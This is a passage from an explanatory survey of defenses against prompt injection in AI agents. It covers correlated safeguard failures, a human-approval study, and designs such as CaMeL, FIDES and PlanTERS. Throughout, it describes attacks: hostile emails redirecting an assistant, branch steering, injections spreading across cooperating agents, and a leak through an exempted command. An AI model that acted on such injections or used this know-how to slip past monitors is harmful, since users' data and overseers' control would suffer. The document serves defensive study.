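When ρ is zero, the combined miss rate is the product of the two rates. With miss rates of 2% and 5%, a modest correlation of 0.36 raises the combined rate from 0.1% to 1.2%, letting through twelve times as many attacks. The guard is still worth having, since the miss rate without it would be 2%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer helps whenever it stops anything that the first one admits.

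### When layers fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards failed together on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing judges from different companies helped little. However, one of the judges and a set of 174 fixed rules jointly missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

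This is a good reason to combine a learned safeguard with one of a different kind, but the 1.3% is only seven actions, so Yang does not conclude that rules and judges fail independently. Nobody adapted attacks to the safeguards, and someone familiar with the rules could design a harmful action to get past all 174. In an area the rules didn't cover, they missed 53% of the actions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem in a stack of seven jailbreak defenses around an older open model. Whenever the data were precise enough for a comparison, multiplying the defenses' separately measured failure rates understated how many attacks got through the full stack. Much of the correlation between the defenses' failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get past any defense. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate measurements.

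Figures from Anthropic show roughly how many of the injections that beat a model also get past a guard. In most of these tests, the guard is a set of probes, which scan tool results and flag likely injections. In the coding test, an attacking program from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios it had already trained on. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Anthropic test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The percentages are shares of individual attempts that succeeded, and the last column divides the rate with the guard by the rate without it.

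| Model and setting | Model alone | With guard | Successful attacks that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, old safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% | 95% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Fable 5.1, browser, auto mode | 2.64% | 0% | 0% |

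In the coding test, Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest of the three models to hijack, but it gained the least from the probes, possibly because attacks subtle enough to beat it also look harmless to a detector. Without the probes, Opus 5 was hijacked nearly five times as often as Sonnet 5. With them, the two models' rates were within three percentage points of each other. A developer who chose between these models by their scores without probes would have expected a much larger difference once the probes were added.

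The zero in the last row is not conclusive, because only 29 attempts, in ten scenarios, succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Counting each scenario as one trial, the 95% upper limit on the guard's miss rate for such attacks is about 26%. In the coding test, the guard stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers that attacker more powerful than real ones are likely to be, because it had trained on the test scenarios.

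One safeguard can also weaken another. When Anthropic's classifier for cybersecurity misuse flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against it. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, although these may have been easier to resist, since the classifier had not flagged them. The same fallback made no noticeable difference on Gray Swan's standard benchmark.

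Layers that work at different points can still make correlated errors, and an attacker who knows about both layers can target both. Anthropic argues that its probes and its action classifier work at different points, so an attack has to defeat each independently. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks got past a model and its guard together. The layers are also less separate than they appear, because a probe's warning goes to the model, which still has to act on it.

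### The study of human approval

Before learned guards, the usual second layer for a coding agent was a person who approved each command. To compare human approval with learned guards, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment rather than on their own projects. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

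Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode would have blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode would have allowed | 6 | 110 |

Here too, the layers tended to miss the same commands. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six, but they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have lowered the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

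Parts of the design may have favored the classifier. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, and no attacker had disguised them to fool the classifier, as Rehberger later did. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study.

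Other research nevertheless supports the main finding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own permission rules for an agent. The agent still took 148 actions beyond its task, 133 of which the participants had personally approved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts gave users too little information. For example, a prompt to run an ordinary-looking setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

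The evidence favors a learned classifier over asking users about every command, but asking about every command is an unusually poor way to use human judgment. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. The gap doesn't reflect attention alone, because people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, but it does suggest that they don't approve everything by reflex. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that how well security warnings work depends strongly on their design, and that an agent's action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it. Asking users only rarely, and telling them where the data will go, might do much better than 13.6%, but Anthropic's study did not test this.

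The study is also only indirect evidence about learned hierarchies, since the classifier is a separate model. But it does show how much a model's own resistance matters when the only other layer is a tired user. If 2% of attacks get past the model and users refuse 13.6% of the resulting actions, about 1.7% of all attacks still succeed.

### Does a strong layer drive out the others?

Critics of learned safeguards worry that a good one will lead people to remove the others, which could leave them less secure even if the model improves. Suppose 2% of attacks get past a model and a guard misses 5% of those, so 0.1% succeed. If a new model lets only 0.5% through and the developer drops the guard as unnecessary, five times as many attacks succeed as before. The claim by Anthropic's staff that auto mode had defeated the lethal trifecta could encourage this decision.

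Defenders reply that many users had already removed the other layer, permission checks. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. Auto mode also sets aside any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the classifier, so for these users a learned safeguard restored checks they had given up.

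Both sides have a point, because removing a layer does more harm when it catches more that the others miss. In Anthropic's study, removing the human reviewers would have let through six more dangerous commands out of 1,053. In Yang's study, removing the fixed rules that back up a judge would have raised the share of missed actions from 1.3% to 10.5%. It is therefore reasonable to replace routine approvals with a classifier, but dangerous to treat the success of a classifier or model as a reason to drop controls that fail in different ways.

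The defenders' reply also doesn't mention using a sandbox to restrict what the agent can reach, instead of relying on the classifier or the tired user. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Willison responded to the study by looking for practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

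## How can privilege be enforced outside the model?

An agent without access to data or tools can do little harm but also little work. Several research groups have designed agents that keep their tools but use ordinary software, not the model's training, to control how untrusted text may affect them.

To compare these designs, suppose a user, Ana, tells her email assistant to find Bob's address in her inbox and send him a report. The inbox contains a hostile email, which could be used for either of two attacks. In the forwarding attack, the email tells the assistant to send the whole inbox to a stranger, an action Ana never requested. In the false-address attack, the email leads the assistant to mistake the stranger's address for Bob's, so the assistant sends the report as Ana requested but to the wrong person.

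An ordinary agent reads the inbox into the same context it uses to decide what to do next, so the model's training is the only defense against either attack.

### Two models that never share text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison's design assumes that it could turn against the user at any moment. A controller, which is conventional software, passes material between them. It would handle Ana's request as follows:

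1. The privileged model asks for the inbox. The controller fetches the emails and stores them in a variable called `emails`, but tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address from `emails`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a second variable, `address`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to send the report to `address`. The controller fills in the value and sends the message.

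The forwarding attack fails because only the quarantined model reads the hostile instruction, and that model can't forward mail. This protection holds however persuasive the instruction is, so nobody has to estimate how often the model resists. But the controller must never pass free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Willison allows an exception for answers the controller can check, such as one category from a fixed list. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake in handling the text could undo it.

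The false address still works because the privileged model can't see the value of `address`. If the hostile email makes the quarantined model return the stranger's address, the controller sends the report there. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 with an almost identical example.

### CaMeL

The DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced a system called CaMeL. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. As Willison explains, the privileged model begins by writing its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. At that point it has seen the user's request but nothing from the inbox. For Ana, the program might be:

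```
emails  = read_inbox()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", emails, output=EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program step by step. It attaches tags called capabilities to each value, which record details such as the value's source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their history. Since `address` came from `emails`, it counts as untrusted, even though the quarantined model returned a correctly formatted email address.

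Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might always allow `read_inbox` but allow `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted. If Ana's policy lists the address as trusted, CaMeL sends the report immediately. Otherwise, it can prompt her to approve the message.

The check doesn't establish whose address it is. If the hostile email had never arrived, the quarantined model might have found Bob's real address, and CaMeL would have stopped at the same point because that address also came from an email. The policy ensures only that text in the inbox can't determine a new recipient without Ana's approval.

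The plan provides control-flow integrity, as defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). An agent has this property if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An email can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. This is enough to stop the forwarding attack. The false address doesn't change the sequence of tool calls, so stopping it also requires the policy check.

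In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policy checks on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agents. They paired 16 tasks with nine attacks each. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would not appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attacker needed, as Ana's plan does for the false address.

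| CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with GPT-5.2, no attack | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5, no attack | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

The left column shows CaMeL with its policy checks off but its two models still kept apart, so the agent still has some defense. That separation alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. The policy checks stopped the rest but lowered task completion by about 30 percentage points. They would probably matter more against a determined attacker, because AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL and don't target its weak points. The completion rates are rough because they come from only 16 tasks, each run three times.

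Two of the five successful attacks exploited an unusual plan. The user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named. The file's author could therefore control the tools without the agent departing from its plan.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a wider test of an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack.

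### Labels in FIDES

Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, and blocks actions that would send it where its labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it.

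When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Using ⊔ for this operation,

T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Bob} ⊔ {Ana, stranger} = {Ana, Bob} ∩ {Ana, stranger} = {Ana}

For example, suppose only an email's sender and recipient may read it. A summary of two emails to Ana, one from Bob and one from the stranger, is then untrusted, and only Ana may read it.

FIDES checks these labels before it runs a tool. Let ℓ(f) be the integrity label on the choice of tool f, and ℓ(a₁), …, ℓ(aₙ) the labels on the arguments, such as the recipient and the message. Under the integrity rule, a call with real consequences may run only if

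ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T

Untrusted data must not have influenced the choice of tool or any argument. Under the confidentiality rule, a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

For an ordinary agent, the integrity rule would make Ana's request impossible. Once the emails had entered its context, everything the model wrote would count as untrusted, including the decision to send the report. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planning model. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can query a quarantined model about the contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-model pattern, which keeps untrusted data out of the planner's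 context. The main difference is that CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time.

The labels for Ana's request would be as follows, assuming that the report is an internal document for her team, which includes Bob.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Email from Bob | Untrusted | Ana and Bob |
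| Email from the stranger | Untrusted | Ana and the stranger |
| Address found by the quarantined model | Untrusted | Ana |
| Report | Trusted | Ana's team |
| Decision to send an email | Trusted | Anyone |

The decision to send is trusted because the planner made it without reading the emails. But the address is untrusted, so the integrity rule blocks the call. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but lets the text depend on untrusted sources such as a web search. That doesn't help Ana, because the recipient's address is untrusted.

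Applying the confidentiality rule to the report is more helpful. If the quarantined model returns the stranger's address, FIDES blocks the call because the stranger is not on Ana's team. If the model returns Bob's real address, FIDES allows the report to be sent. A policy that used only this rule would allow Ana's request to be completed and still keep the report from the stranger, provided the list of readers was accurate. The hostile email could still cause the report to go to the wrong member of the team, and the rule would not protect a document that anyone may read. Costa and colleagues say that this rule alone doesn't prevent prompt injection but bounds its effect.

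FIDES can also limit how much information untrusted text can convey. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, and the label records that restriction. Suppose the model had to choose among 64 addresses Ana had written to before. The hostile email could then convey at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits through the answer. It could make the model pick the wrong acquaintance, but it could not introduce a new address. A policy could reasonably accept such an answer for a routine report, though perhaps not for a salary file.

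On AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. FIDES hides data in variables, which reduced the number to 21 with its policy checks off. Those 21 succeeded because the planner can open a variable and read the contents, and without the checks nothing stops it from acting on what it has read. With the checks on, no injections succeeded, after Costa and colleagues excluded three that they judged the benchmark had miscounted.

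### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) generalized these ideas into six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six restrict the agent to certain kinds of task so that once it has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

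| Pattern | What it permits | What it prevents | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Tool results influencing the model | Choose among the predefined actions, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The agent carries out tool calls that it fixed in advance | New tool calls | Alter the content of a planned call, such as an email's text |
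| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the agent reads another | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads | Untrusted text reaching the planner | Falsify a value in the plan |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program in advance and then runs it | New steps in the program | Falsify a value, unless a policy check blocks its use |
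| Context minimization | The agent acts on a request, then deletes it before writing the reply | Instructions in the request affecting the reply | Affect the action taken before the deletion |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Context minimization addresses a different threat, a hostile user. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words from its context, and writes its answer from the search results.

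Not every pattern suits Ana's request. An action selector couldn't search her inbox, because it never receives what a tool returns. A map-reduce design could have a separate model look for Bob's address in each email, and a simple program could then compare the answers. If a genuine email gave a different address from the hostile one, the program would detect the conflict and could ask Ana, but it would find no conflict if only the hostile email gave an address.

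The patterns also differ in how widely they apply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten example applications and found that three of the patterns suited an email and calendar assistant. They proposed only the dual-model pattern for a software engineering agent, which has to read unfamiliar code and documentation.

### Permissions for tools and arguments

A simpler approach checks each tool call against written permissions without restricting what the model reads. Progent, a system for writing and enforcing such permissions, applies its policies to tool names and arguments, as Dongol notes. A policy for Ana's assistant might allow the email tool to send only to addresses at her company. If the stranger's address is outside the company, both attacks fail no matter how thoroughly the model has been misled.

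Such a rule is weak because it checks the address but not where the address came from. If Bob works for another company, Ana has to allow outside addresses, and the rule can no longer distinguish his address from the stranger's. CaMeL would still detect that the address came from an email and prompt her about it.

In *SecureClaw*'s adapted tests, Progent completed 59 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded against it and none against CaMeL. The results depend on the policies as well as the software, since stricter Progent rules would have blocked more attacks and probably more legitimate work. They also come from the developers of a competing system.

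Permissions have to cover every route by which an agent can act. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one, which an injection could use to leak secret keys. According to the paper, the checks can be spread across several points, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy for outgoing network traffic, if together they cover every relevant action.

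The same paper analyzes eleven real attacks on agents. It classifies all eleven as failures to control where information flowed, but only about half as cases of excessive permissions. A permission list that didn't track data would therefore not have fully addressed many of them.

### Agents that operate a screen

All these designs assume that tools have clear meanings, such as "send an email to this address". A computer-use agent instead looks at screenshots and clicks on the screen. It normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one, so a planner that can't see the screen seems unable to choose the clicks.

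*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) solved this by having the planner write a program with branches for all the situations it might encounter. At each branch point, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another model answers a yes-or-no question the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a login page is visible. The interpreter uses the answer to select a branch. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

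In Ana's case, a hostile email on the screen could not make the assistant open a new message and forward the inbox, because the plan contains no such steps. However, the policy check on the recipient is hard to reproduce. The interpreter receives only a click at a set of coordinates. That click could send a message, delete a file or open a website, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues left out policies for this reason. In their web browser tests, hostile content misled the vision model and directed the agent to an attacker's website using only steps already in the plan, an attack they call branch steering. Cross-checks by other models did not reliably stop it.

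The team reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when the agent gets five plans per task and only one has to work. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense, the protected agent completed 62 with five plans but only 31 with one. Stronger planning models did better, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Foerster and colleagues also built a version based on FIDES. Given five plans, it completed about the same share of tasks, but it processed nearly 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because FIDES calls the planner at every step. The CaMeL version, which calls the planner once, processed less than twice as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

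### Agents that instruct other agents

Control-flow integrity can also be lost when several protected agents work together. Suppose Ana's assistant finds the address but delegates the sending to a separate mail agent. The assistant writes "Send the report to" and fills in the address from its variable. The mail agent treats the completed sentence as its user's instruction, so its planner, a privileged model, reads all of it. If the variable contains a hostile instruction instead of an address, the planner reads that too.

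Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all running CaMeL without additional policies. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An injection in the applicant database led the last agent to email the data to an outsider as well, even though each agent followed its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each member has it.

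The multi-CaMeL defense gives agents one channel for instructions in plain language and another for untrusted values, which the receiving planner can refer to but not read. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

### What researchers have proved about these designs

A score of zero on AgentDojo has the same limits as any other test in which no attack succeeded. But because plain software makes the decisions in these designs, researchers can also prove properties of them, which nobody has done for a trained model's obedience.

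The strongest classical property is noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on private data. Costa and colleagues considered this too restrictive for practical use and proved a weaker property for FIDES. It prevents private data from flowing directly to an outsider but not from affecting the agent's visible choices. For example, an outsider could learn something from whether the agent sends a message.

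Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL tracks private data. For instance, CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so it misses secrets that a program reveals by leaving a variable unchanged. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, whose interpreter has machine-checked proofs of noninterference. CaMeL had no comparable proof, so LLMbda is much closer to Anderson's demand for a mechanism that people can fully analyze. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the planning model, provided that the developers have labeled the data correctly, put checks on the sensitive tools and not allowed the plan to override any labels.

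An agent in LLMbda can override a label by explicitly endorsing an untrusted value, for example to pay a bill using the account number in a file. With endorsement, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were variants of the false-address attack, in a task where the user told the agent to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file. Blocking the use of file contents stops this attack, but also stops the agent from paying genuine bills that way.

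### PlanTERS

Noninterference would rule out many useful agents, including any that tells outsiders when its user is free for a meeting. PlanTERS, the framework Dongol published in November 2026, uses a looser standard. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text.

Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. The agent leaks the difference between them if some attacker input makes it behave visibly differently in the two cases. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks such a difference, the attacker could also have told s₁ from s₂ by sending some input to the reference agent. This definition allows an injection to obtain the user's calendar if an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too, but not a password reset code, which the reference agent would never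 send.

This standard doesn't cover all of Ana's problem. Suppose the hostile email contains no instruction and only states that Bob has a new address. A model that never obeys untrusted instructions could still treat the statement as true, and then the reference agent would also send the report to the stranger. By this definition, the injection would have added nothing, so the agent can count as secure even though it sent Ana's report to a stranger.

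The central result, a fence theorem, is that an agent with a fence is relatively secure whatever its plan. A fence is a monitor that removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. If the model obeys an injection, the monitor silently refuses the call, and the reference agent waits during that step. The attacker sees the same messages in the same order from both. The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single tool call, and that the private data doesn't affect when the model obeys.

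A fence would protect Ana's inbox but also stop her assistant from sending the report, because the assistant has to read the inbox first. Dongol notes that a monitor is trivially secure if it refuses everything, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on further conditions, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. "Secure" often means secure only against the attack in that example. The table includes the examples most relevant to Ana's assistant.

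| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools stay available after the agent reads an email | Leaks | An injected call can send private data out |
| Monitor removes the tools at the first untrusted read | Secure | It refuses every injected call |
| User approves the next use of the email tool | Leaks | An injected call can use up the approval first |
| User approves the exact message and recipient | Secure, unless the attacker can observe timing | An injected call can only send what the user approved |
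| Two models, no labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can put private notes into an answer that the plan sends |
| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Secure, unless refused requests are visible | The monitor refuses to send anything private, including honest replies |
| The same, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The choice of branch reveals private data |

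Approving the exact call suits Ana best. If the assistant asks her to confirm the full address as well as the file, the hostile email can't redirect the report after she agrees. She still has to notice if the address is wrong.

In the last row, the labels track the data the program copies but not the choices it makes. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to close that gap, but Dongol hasn't yet analyzed that mode.

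### The assumptions behind the proofs

The PlanTERS theorems apply to a real agent only if the software around it meets seven conditions:

- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter steps.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted text enters the model's context only after the monitor allows the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
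- The attacker can't observe the monitor or the agent's internal steps. Displaying a reply to the user must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
- A new session erases everything the model has retained from untrusted text, including any long-term memory.
- The attacker can't write to sources that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

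An engineer can check each of these conditions by examining the software, without predicting how the model will respond to a particular email. But any of them can fail in an ordinary product, for instance if the agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

PlanTERS also covers only leaks. If an injection made Ana's assistant delete her inbox without revealing anything, that would not be a violation under the theorems. They assume that the planner understood her request correctly, and they don't cover groups of agents, or tools whose replies depend on the agent's query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. They also don't apply to an ordinary agent that chooses each tool call as it goes, because without a plan fixed before the first untrusted read, there is no reference agent to compare it with.

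## What do outside controls miss, and what do they cost?

Even when the surrounding software meets every condition of the proofs, an agent can still do anything its policy allows. An attacker can exploit those permitted actions, and a policy strict enough to prevent this may stop the agent from doing its job.

### False data in a permitted action

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay an emailed invoice on which an attacker has changed the account number. The assistant does only what she asked, as with the false address, but the money goes to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that false data can reach a tool's arguments even if the agent obeys no outside instruction. A flow rule strict enough to stop this payment would also stop genuine ones, as Garby and colleagues found with bills.

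*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests for value attacks. In one set of 40 cases, a user asks an agent to install a plugin for a text editor, and the online discussion it consults contains a malicious link. The computer-use version of CaMeL restricts the form of the quarantined model's answers, but this doesn't help here because a malicious link can have the same form as a genuine one.

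Defenders of outside controls reply that a policy can restrict the values used in an action, such as a payment's recipient and amount, as well as the action itself. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a policy for each request and a program checks every tool call against it. The policy can refer to what the agent has already read. If Ana asks the agent to refund whoever sent her money last week, the agent must first read her transactions and can then make only a payment that matches one of them. An attacker who had sent her $1 might get $1 back, but could not redirect a larger refund.

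To measure the worst case, the team assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether a policy written for the specific task would permit any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. On Toolathlon, a simple list of allowed tools ruled out about half as many. Only the model's own resistance could stop the remaining 5–7% of attacks on AgentDojo and 15–38% on Toolathlon.

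### Who writes the policy

"Do not share sensitive data" is a reasonable instruction for an employee, but a program can't check it, because someone has to decide which data is sensitive, what counts as sharing, and who may receive what. A checkable version might block any email to an outside address that has a file from the payroll folder attached. That rule misses a salary typed into the email itself, and it blocks a payslip sent to the employee's personal email address.

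*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a translation from a written instruction to a formal policy as correct if the two agree on every decision the agent could face. The instruction is ambiguous, so nobody can check this directly, and any automatic check is probabilistic.

People could write the policies by hand, but a general-purpose assistant needs a different one for each task. Having a model write them brings back the unreliable component that outside enforcement was meant to replace. Tiffany and colleagues reply that their policy-writing model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a hostile email can't influence it. That addresses attacks, but the model can still make mistakes when it writes a policy. They also acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy, which might permit harmful actions.

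Mistakes can be common when models write access-control policies. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model given one attempt wrote incorrect rules for 62.5% of the policies that were supposed to deny access. A typical error replaces "the assigned nurse" with any nurse. Syntax checks don't catch such errors. After automatic repair, models in *Reparo* (2026) wrote policies that were valid in their policy language 99–100% of the time, but a valid policy can still make the wrong decisions. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes the same point about hand-written rules, which can be deterministic and still incorrect.

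Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a program to check each draft policy for syntax errors and contradictions, and a model to judge whether the draft captures the meaning of the original instructions. They applied this method to an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and the automatic version covered more.

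Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks against the policy, which blocked 253 of the 259 runs that tried to change a record. The two rules that were triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. An agent that knew the rules might have complied, so the policy wasn't necessarily wrong. But the team, which works for the security company Sondera, didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job under the policy.

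Other systems give the model a smaller role. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes policies, and the system deploys them only after a solver proves that they preserve predefined rules. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification, a program that checks compliance, and a proof that the program matches the specification. A person still has to compare the specification with the original policy. The proofs rule out many errors, but someone has to get the predefined rules or the specification right.

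A policy also needs an authoritative source for the agent's purpose. Sapien takes the purpose from the user's request without checking it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) instead derives it from the organization's rules, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority, and checks the user's request against the result. A lower-priority source can add detail but can't permit what a higher one forbids, so this is an instruction hierarchy for writing policies.

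The Microsoft team tested whether a written profile of the agent's purpose helped a classifier sort requests into legitimate, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious ones. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45% with the raw configuration to 79% with the profile. Despite this large gain, the classifier still makes too many errors to be the only thing enforcing an agent's purpose.

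### Labels that spread

Even under a good policy, labels can block harmless actions. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the output has to take the strictest labels of everything the model has read. Suppose Ana gives her assistant three jobs in one conversation: read a client's email, check a budget that only she and Carol may see, and tell Bob that lunch is at noon. If the assistant reads everything directly, its labels change as follows.

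| Step | Integrity of the assistant's context | Who may read what it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the client's email | Untrusted | Ana and the client |
| Check the budget | Untrusted | Ana |
| Write to Bob | Untrusted | Ana |

The list of readers shrinks at the second step because only Ana may read both documents. The message about lunch contains nothing from the email or the budget, but the integrity and confidentiality rules would both block it, because it counts as untrusted and Bob isn't one of its permitted readers.

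CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem, called label creep, by hiding documents from the planner, but it returns if the planner has to read one. Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, so that each sees less. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of such tasks without running any language models. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly, when there were more agents, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But directly connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and someone has to monitor them all. Even the ideal arrangement for each task didn't eliminate label creep.

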